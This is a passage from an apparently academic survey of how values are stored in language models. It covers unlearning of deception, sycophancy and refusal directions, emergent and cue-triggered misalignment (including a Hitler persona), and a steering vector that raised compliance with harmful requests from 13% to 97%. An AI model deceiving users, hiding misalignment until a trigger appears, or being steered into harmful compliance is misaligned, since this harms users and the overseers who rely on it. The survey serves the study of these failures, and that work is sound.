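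Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, measured several such columns in two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally but wrongly when a system prompt told it to please a user with a mistaken belief. The model could already answer these questions correctly, so there was no fact to forget. They trained it to give its neutral answer under the system prompt too.

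Deception on new questions fell from 67% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50% to 2.5% in the other model, though ten training steps on deceptive answers could bring most of it back. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge showed little or no loss. But when users or developers asked the models to keep 30 secrets, QwQ kept only two, down from 27, and the other model kept two, down from 28. Both also followed harmless instructions in the system prompt less often.

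According to Tang and Khanna, training taught the models to behave as if their system prompts weren't there, because the neutral answers came from prompts without the instruction to please the user. QwQ's reasoning mentioned the user in 34% of cases, down from nearly 100%. This is a better explanation than that honesty and secrecy are opposite ends of one value. A general aversion to saying false things should have disrupted role-play, fiction writing and arguing for an assigned side, but the models remained just as willing to do all three.

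They tested this by changing the training answers so that the reasoning acknowledged the pressure and then declined to give in to it. This restored the mentions of the user, but QwQ still kept only nine secrets. After they also added a retain set of harmless instructions and secrets, it kept 28, and deception stayed at 1%. Deceiving users and keeping secrets are therefore separable in this model, at least with training aimed at both. The original loss of secrecy came mostly from a shared dependence on the system prompt. A matrix without a column for following instructions would not have shown this.

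## Are different values stored together or apart?

We can't tell from a single misalignment rate whether a model stores honesty with kindness or apart from it. To find out, researchers have looked for directions and neurons that belong to particular values, then altered them and checked what else changed.

### Three kinds of goodness

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. "Value" here means how good something is, not what a model's choices favor. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, they kept the actions and added a background object at one of four prices, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist.

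People rated grammar almost independently of morality, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the two ratings, but many models did not. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop, while people gave it 8.22. The model also rated objects as cheaper in sentences about wrongdoing, though in most of those sentences the object played no part in the harm. The table shows the correlation between each model's moral ratings and its other ratings, before and after an instruction to reason step by step.

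| Model | Grammar | Grammar, with reasoning | Price | Price, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.89 | −0.01 |

Of about 30 models, 11 showed a statistically significant effect for grammar and 19 for price. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open models Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b showed neither effect, with correlations below 0.1. The number of parameters didn't predict the effect. The models' moral ratings closely matched people's and barely depended on grammar or price, so the effect ran in only one direction.

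Cho and colleagues also checked whether the models were responding to pleasantness instead of morality. They wrote morally neutral sentences, some pleasant (the first warm day after a long winter) and some unpleasant (a dead rat behind a cupboard). Pleasantness had a mean correlation of 0.18 with grammar ratings, about half the figure for morality. The results for price were less clear. In Qwen2.5 7B, pleasantness predicted price ratings better than morality did (0.85 compared with 0.73). But when they wrote sentences that partly separated pleasantness from morality, this model's moral ratings still predicted its price ratings with pleasantness held constant (0.46).

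#### Reversing the moral direction

Cho and colleagues then took the mean-difference direction d between good and bad deeds and changed the residual stream to

h′ = h − 2(h · d)d

The 2 reverses the stream's component along d. They used this reversal because ordinary ablation, which has a 1 in place of the 2, had no reliable effect even on moral ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, reversing the component in the middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. At the best layer, it raised the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also became more accurate, while ratings of animals' sizes didn't change. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B gave similar results.

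Oddly, a reversal makes these ratings more accurate. Suppose a price rating is p + m, where p follows the real price and m is an unrelated moral contribution. Reversing all of m would give p − m, which is just as inaccurate. The direction therefore probably carried only part of m. If it carried half, for example, the reversed half would cancel the rest.

When the models reasoned step by step, every significant correlation with grammar disappeared, as did 15 of the 19 with price. Most of these models can evidently tell the kinds of goodness apart, but don't when they give a quick rating.

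Cho and colleagues suspect that emergent misalignment has the same cause, with fine-tuning shifting one kind of goodness and related kinds shifting with it. They haven't tested this, and gpt-oss-20b seems to be a counterexample. Its ratings show no entanglement, yet Minegishi and colleagues made it broadly misaligned by training it on insecure code. Its activations could still be entangled in a way that doesn't show up in its ratings. A direct test would be to have misaligned models rate the same sentences.

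### Neurons for basic values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people everywhere share ten basic values, including benevolence, power and tradition. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite, and grouped them into four broader values.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, looked for MLP neurons behind the four broader values, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model a description of someone who held a value, or its opposite, and had it answer questions about everyday situations accordingly. For each neuron they calculated

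δ = p₊ − p₋

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of prompts for the value and for its opposite on which the neuron was active. They kept neurons with a difference of at least 3 percentage points. To strengthen a value, they multiplied the activations of its neurons by 1 + 2δ and suppressed the neurons for its opposite. A neuron active on 60% of one set of prompts and 50% of the other would have its activation multiplied by 1.2. These edits moved the answers toward the chosen value, and in nearly every comparison across four models they did so more than edits to neurons found by three other methods.

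That comparison scores only the edited value, so it fills in only the diagonal of an interference matrix and can't show a double dissociation between values. The neurons may also be partly involved in obedience, because every prompt told the model which value to adopt.

### Values by default and on request

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values a model expresses by default with those it expresses when told to. They collected replies to 26,334 real user queries, once with no system prompt and once with a prompt to prioritize one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. The difference in average activations between the two groups gave a default vector and a prompted vector for each value.

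The two vectors for a value overlapped, so the researchers also removed from each vector the part along the other. The table shows the average increase in the value's score, across the ten values and five languages, when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was steered with each version.

| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (scored 0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
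| Default, overlap removed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Without the part they share, the prompted and default vectors each kept about half their effect in free-form answers. On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept almost three-quarters of its effect and the default vector about a quarter. The part unique to the prompted vector therefore seems to matter most when the model rates itself on a fixed scale.

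Han and colleagues found a similar division among MLP neurons. For each value, they took the plane containing both vectors, with one axis for what the vectors have in common and a perpendicular axis for how they differ. They called a neuron shared, default-only or prompted-only if its output, projected onto the plane, lay within 30° of the matching direction. A neuron pointing in a random direction in the plane would have a one-in-six chance of falling into each group, so finding all three is unsurprising. Amplifying the neurons gives better evidence. Both the shared neurons and those in the other two groups could strengthen a value, but the shared ones often did so more.

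The shared axes for the ten values also roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, while the axes for the differences did not. Benevolence, for instance, lay near other values about people's welfare. A model could have learned this arrangement from how people write about values, whatever its own priorities are. Still, if nearby values share directions, training on one should disturb its neighbors more than its opposites, or push its opposites the other way.

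The differences between the prompted and default vectors were similar across all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. Han and colleagues averaged these differences and added the result to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while using a system prompt to urge it to comply with harmful requests. The success rate on one set of requests rose from 13% to 97%. So instructing a model to hold a value also makes it generally more obedient. This obedience would affect every row of a matrix built with such prompts and make the values look more closely linked than they are.

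### Harmfulness and refusal

A model that refuses a harmful request might represent the request as harmful and then decline it, or it might have only one direction for "refuse this". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. A few fixed tokens follow each user request to mark its end. At the last token of the request itself, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model later accepted it. At the last fixed token, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

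Each position gave a direction, and adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed a harmless request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

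The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, since a push toward refusing is unlikely to produce that word. The other half of the test is weaker. A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong summary of the work, pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction promotes words of refusal, which can include "No". If so, the model might have answered "No" because of that push, and not because it still represented the request as harmless.

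Two other results support the idea that refusal can change without changing the model's judgment of harm. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left their internal signal of harmfulness largely intact, and Orgad and colleagues found that models mostly still recognize harm when they no longer give harmful answers. The influence appears to run one way, from the judgment of harm to refusal.

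How separate the two directions look also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B they are tightly coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late layers, and that the same pattern appears in five model families. An experimenter who examined only one layer could therefore conclude either that the directions are coupled or that they are separate.

#### Kinds of harm and kinds of refusal

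Different kinds of harm can have separate directions in a model and still have much in common. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1* describes directions for different kinds of harm that never merge during training but occupy a common, structured space. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025), which also examines many kinds of harm, finds that steering along one dominant direction nearly eliminates harmfulness with little loss of usefulness.

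Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions vary less than harmfulness directions from one kind of harm to another, but refusals for different reasons can still have different directions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B: refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model itself. Their directions are 75° apart. Ablation aligned with either direction mainly reduces the corresponding kind of refusal, which is a double dissociation.

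Zhao and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment may arise because fine-tuning acts on refusal signals shared across many subjects. This could explain why the models in Mushtaq and colleagues' study stopped refusing in domains they hadn't been trained on. But the explanation doesn't fit the insecure-code models that Betley and colleagues studied, which became malicious while still refusing most harmful requests.

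### Kinds of sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studied agreement with a user's false claims, agreement with true claims, and flattery. It used simple questions that the model could answer correctly, so agreeing with a false claim couldn't be due to ignorance. In Qwen3-30B, the activation directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (a cosine of 0.99) and almost perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The direction for flattery was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

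They then steered three models along each direction. In each cell of the table, the first number is the change in the targeted behavior and the second is the largest change in either of the other two behaviors. Both are in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Behavior steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
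| Agreement with true claims | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The experiment can't establish that the two kinds of agreement are as separate as these figures make them look. Before steering, the models agreed with essentially every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered agreement with false claims upward and agreement with true claims downward. A single mechanism controlling both kinds of agreement would give the same results. Strengthening it would mainly add agreement with false claims and weakening it would mainly reduce agreement with true ones, because agreement with true claims could hardly rise and agreement with false claims could hardly fall.

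A harder set of questions is more informative because Qwen3-30B, before steering, agreed with the user's misinformation in about half its answers. Steering agreement with false claims changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as it changed agreement with true claims. When agreement with true claims was steered instead, it changed 2.9 times as much as agreement with false claims. These questions also give more convincing evidence that praise is separate from agreement with false claims, because both had room to rise and each rose with little change in the other.

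*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a direction meant to capture sycophancy and found that it represented agreement in general. The direction's side effects depended on the prompt's wording. It reduced agreement with correct statements of hard facts by 30% when the prompt was neutral, but by only 3% when the prompt was casual, like the examples used to find the direction.

The two studies are compatible. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction averaged from mixed examples will overlap with the directions for everything in the mixture. Steering along it can change several behaviors together even if each has its own direction. Training data that mix flattery with false agreement could link the two in an interference matrix for the same reason.

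### Representing a value, stating it and acting on it

A model has to represent cruelty both to avoid it and to be cruel, so we can't tell from a direction for cruelty alone which one the model favors. We also have to know how the model uses the direction, and these experiments measured different things. Cho and colleagues measured representations and stated judgments, and left models' choices to future work. Zhao and colleagues compared a stated judgment with an action, refusing.

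A model can use different parts of the same moral knowledge to judge and to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped parts of an OLMo model's moral representation between prompts. Swapping more dimensions kept increasing the effect on moral judgments, but the effect on refusal stopped increasing after the first dimension, which represented harm. A change elsewhere in the moral representation could therefore alter this model's moral judgments without altering what it refuses.

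Han and colleagues also tested steered models on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games in which a player can gain power by behaving unethically. Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering it toward benevolence reduced both. So at least some of their directions can affect choices as well as answers to questionnaires. But this doesn't show that the unsteered model relies on those directions when it makes choices.

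### What would a mixed arrangement look like in the matrix?

Suppose each value has a part of its own and also depends on one shared part. Training against value *i* moves the shared part by an amount a_i, and value *j* depends on the shared part with strength b_j. If the effects are small enough to add up, the entries off the diagonal are

M_ij = a_i b_j

and each diagonal entry also includes the effect on the value's own part. This table of invented falls in score follows the rule.

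| Trained against | Honesty | Kindness | Fairness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 40 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Kindness | 10 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Fairness | 15 | 9 | 37 | 3 |
| Refusal | 5 | 3 | 4 | 51 |

The rows are proportional to each other away from the diagonal. For example, training against honesty lowers both fairness and refusal twice as much as training against kindness does. The off-diagonal entries also predict what each diagonal entry would be if the values depended only on the shared part. For honesty, the prediction is 12 × 15 / 9 = 20. The actual fall is 40, so the other 20 points come from honesty's own part. If the values were entirely separate, every off-diagonal entry would be zero.

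The shared part could be willingness to answer rather than a value, as in the three-weight model. If neighboring values in Schwartz's circle share something extra, benevolence and universalism should affect each other more than proportionality predicts.

A one-way link would make the table asymmetric. If judgments of harm influence refusal, training that changes what a model considers harmful should also change what it refuses, but training against refusal should have little effect on its judgments. To detect this, the table needs separate columns for harm judgments and refusals. It should include judgments made with and without step-by-step reasoning, because Cho and colleagues' models often gave different ratings in the two cases.

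## When a behavior disappears, is it erased or only suppressed?

Tang and Khanna trained two models to stop deceiving users, yet ten training steps could bring most of the deception back. A behavior can disappear because the model has lost whatever produced it, or because something now keeps it from reaching the output. An interference matrix shows the same number in both cases. If training erased the behavior, the weights it changed are a good place to look for where the behavior was stored. If training only suppressed it, those weights show where the model controls the behavior, which may be stored somewhere else.

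### Testing by retraining

Suppose a model has many items of knowledge, and its score on item *i* is

s_i = g·k_i

where k_i is the stored item and g is a gate that all the items share. Every score is zero if the gate is closed (g = 0 and each k_i = 1) and also if the items are gone (g = 1 and each k_i = 0). Now retrain the model on item 1 with a step of 0.1. With the gate closed, the slope of s_1 is 1 for g and 0 for k_1, so the step raises g to 0.1 and the scores on all the other items rise to 0.1 too. With the items gone, the step raises only k_1, and the other scores stay at zero. If items that nobody retrained come back, the model still had them.

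*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) applies this test to facts. Under its strict definition of removal, a model that has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 should have the same weights, apart from random variation in training, as it would have had if the year had been 1949.

Researchers used three methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn facts such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on 628 of the unlearned questions and tested it on 157 others, chosen so that knowing some answers wouldn't help much with the rest. Most of the knowledge from pre-training was still there. On questions about it, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high as the original model did after the same retraining. The true recovery is slightly lower, because guessing gets about a quarter of four-option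 questions right. For example, if the original model scored 80%, the unlearned one would score about 70%, and subtracting 25 points from each gives a recovery of a little over 80%.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so the model had lost most of these facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes from fine-tuning are shallow and easy to reverse. Model organisms also get their faults from fine-tuning, so a method that erases a model organism's fault might only suppress a similar tendency that came from pre-training.

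If retraining on some items doesn't bring back the others, the test is less conclusive, because the model may have suppressed each item separately. Retraining on one item would then restore only that item. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by teaching birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and then training only the second half to withhold some of them. Retraining still raised accuracy on the withheld birthdays from 35% to 83%, but they expect the test to fail if a model hides each fact in a different place.

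Whether retraining brings a behavior back also depends on the examples used. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on harmless sentences with the same form as the forgotten ones restored forgotten content after a few updates, while retraining on sentences about the same topic sometimes restored none. An experimenter who picked examples by topic could therefore mistake suppression for erasure.

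Hidden knowledge can also come back without retraining. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) measures how unlearning shifts a model's activations and uses the difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector to an unlearned model recovered some of the forgotten information, while control vectors recovered much less. The researchers tuned the vector's strength on the forgotten facts themselves, so they treat the result as an upper limit.

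### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Ordinary fine-tuning may also suppress behaviors more than it erases them. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count the letter *a* in strings. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*, so a model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the original ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition to an existing ability a *wrapper*, and it resembles the thin gate among the four pictures of storage.

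They also trained models to write simple children's stories and fine-tuned them in six ways to leave out plot twists. Four of the six models still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, so they had hardly lost the behavior. In the other two, the rate fell to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never been trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of training on such stories, these two reached 56% and 44%, while the control reached 31%. This suggests the two models had retained some of what they had learned about twists, but the control caught up by 3,000 steps.

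Without a control like this, it is hard to tell whether relearning is fast. A later study, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), trained networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on a version with some rules deleted. The longer the fine-tuning, the longer the networks took to relearn the deleted rules. Partway through fine-tuning, the networks still relearned most levels of the grammar faster than a new network could learn them. The lowest level took longer than in a new network because retraining first had to undo the suppression, so slow relearning does not prove that a behavior was erased.

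### Restoring good conduct

When GPT-4o becomes misaligned, it may have lost its good character or only stopped showing it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes retraining a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After 35 training steps on secure code, using little more than a hundred examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were. The paper calls this recovery "emergent re-alignment". The model again gave good answers on many subjects that the retraining didn't cover, which suggests that its original character had survived.

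This evidence is harder to interpret for behaviors than for facts. Deeb and Roger chose facts that couldn't be guessed from each other, but one kind of good conduct may well be guessable from another. A model that had never behaved well might learn to do so from a hundred good examples, just as GPT-4o learned to behave badly from bad code. To rule this out, an experimenter could train a model that never had the good character on the same examples. Such a model would be hard to find, because pre-training text contains so many descriptions of decent people.

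After 180 steps of realignment, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original levels. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had evidently stopped most of the misbehavior from spreading to other areas without fully undoing the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

#### Longer answers and lasting alignment

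In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. Rao and colleagues conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled. Their results show most clearly that the *immunity* disappears, since the model still realigned after training on the matched answers. Nadaf reads the experiment this way too, and points out that the team had generated the long answers for its own realignment data. The finding therefore doesn't directly explain GPT-4o's recovery,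 but it shows that similar experiments need answers of matched length.

Misaligning the model a second time doesn't show that any of the first misalignment remained after realignment, because the original model was easy to misalign too. A better test would be whether it takes fewer bad examples to misalign the realigned model than it took to misalign the original.

### Editing the weights after training

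In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing the persona subspace from the activations during training, but three attempts to remove misalignment afterwards by editing the weights failed.

In one edit, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight changes in Turner and colleagues' medical, financial and sports organisms. This did not reduce broad misalignment in any of the three, which Nadaf attributes to the component's small size (0.3% of the total change). Size can't be the whole explanation, since Orgad and colleagues obtained large effects by removing about 0.001% of a model's weights. The directions Nadaf edited also overlap with the misalignment direction about as little as random ones would, so they were probably the wrong ones to edit.

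Another edit was meant to separate a lasting tendency to misbehave from the ability to portray a bad writer. It reduced the ability at least as much as the tendency, although the test was too weak to rule out some separation.

#### The dose test

The remaining edit stopped certain weight matrices from writing to the persona subspace. To find out whether this had removed the disposition or only hidden it, Nadaf added increasing doses of the persona direction to the edited model's activations and recorded the dose at which the model began to favor misaligned replies. If the edit had removed the machinery behind these replies, the model should have needed a higher dose and responded less to each increase. Instead, both the edited and unedited models began to respond at a dose of 0.15, and the edited model's response was about 1.2 times as steep as the unedited model's.

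Nadaf then extracted the persona structure again from the edited model. About 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear, so other parts of the network must still have been writing to that subspace.

These results are good evidence that the edited model could still represent and act out a bad character, but weaker evidence about whether it was disposed to do so. The original, well-behaved model also contains the persona structure and becomes misaligned at a high enough dose. An edit could leave both of these facts unchanged and still make the model less likely to adopt the character on its own.

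The three edits failed, but another edit might still work. All three used the same set of weight directions. Harmful training had concentrated much more of its change in another set, which Nadaf didn't try editing after training. Nadaf also judged the edits by the probabilities of fixed replies, not by newly written answers.

### Misalignment that returns under a trigger

A behavior can be absent from ordinary tests and return when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for this in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They asked the usual questions for detecting emergent misalignment, with and without a cue from training. For most of the models in the table, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. For the model trained on code for teaching, it was a remark that the answer was for a class.

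| Training | Model | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | about 0.04% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

The cues alone don't explain these rates. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the Python prompt before fine-tuning, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost none to the teaching prompt.

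When a model trained on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 good chats, it showed very little misalignment, even with the cue. This is much closer to erasure than the result of mixing good and bad data, though a different cue might have revealed more misalignment.

In Betley and colleagues' control, insecure code written for teaching caused no broad misalignment. This largely holds for GPT-4o, which gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the teaching cue. In GPT-4.1, however, the stated purpose partly confined the misalignment to similar prompts instead of preventing it.

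A cue can bring a behavior back even if it means the opposite of the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give answers that fit Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without that instruction, but nearly always did with it if the question also used the answer format from training. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also led them to answer as Hitler a substantial share of the time. As in the relearning experiments, similar wording seems to matter more than similar meaning.

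A model trained on mixed data may have learned from the start to misbehave only in certain contexts, in which case "suppressed" is the wrong word. Either way, the interference matrix needs at least two columns for each behavior, one for ordinary prompts and one for prompts that resemble the training data.

### Does finding a value show where to change it?

A successful edit may not show where the model stored what changed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared two kinds of evidence about 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact by causal tracing, they gave the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in", added noise to its representation of "Paris" so that it lost the answer, and copied the undamaged activations back into a few layers. The more this restored the right answer, the more information about the fact those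 layers carried. They then edited one MLP layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default layer for this editing method, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13).

Edits at layer 6 were 99% successful on average, which left little variation for tracing to predict. That can't fully explain the result, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing facts, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in edit success. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. Causal tracing finds where the intact model carries a fact, which may not be where an edit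 is effective.

Something similar seems to happen with truthfulness. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied Alpaca-7B's answers to questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They picked the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering these heads with a mean-difference direction made the model more truthful, while steering random heads usually didn't. This looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

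The difference largely disappeared when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets of 16 then often worked as well as the selected set, and about as well as training across the whole model. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five was among the best at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The selected heads kept a small advantage only on multiple-choice questions.

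So the warning applies to at least one value-like behavior in one model. It applies most strongly to experiments that *add* a behavior, because many parts of a network may be able to produce it. Removing a part tests whether the intact model needs that part, and removing random parts as a control can still clearly fail to change the behavior. When Orgad and colleagues removed random weights, for example, harmful answers hardly changed.

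Fine-tuning also adds behavior, so the same doubt applies to the rows of an interference matrix. An experimenter could remove parts of each layer to find out which layers a model's honesty depends on, then train fresh copies to be dishonest, letting only one layer change in each copy. If dishonesty were just as easy to train in layers that honesty doesn't depend on, the weights that fine-tuning changes would be a poor guide to where the model stores its honesty.
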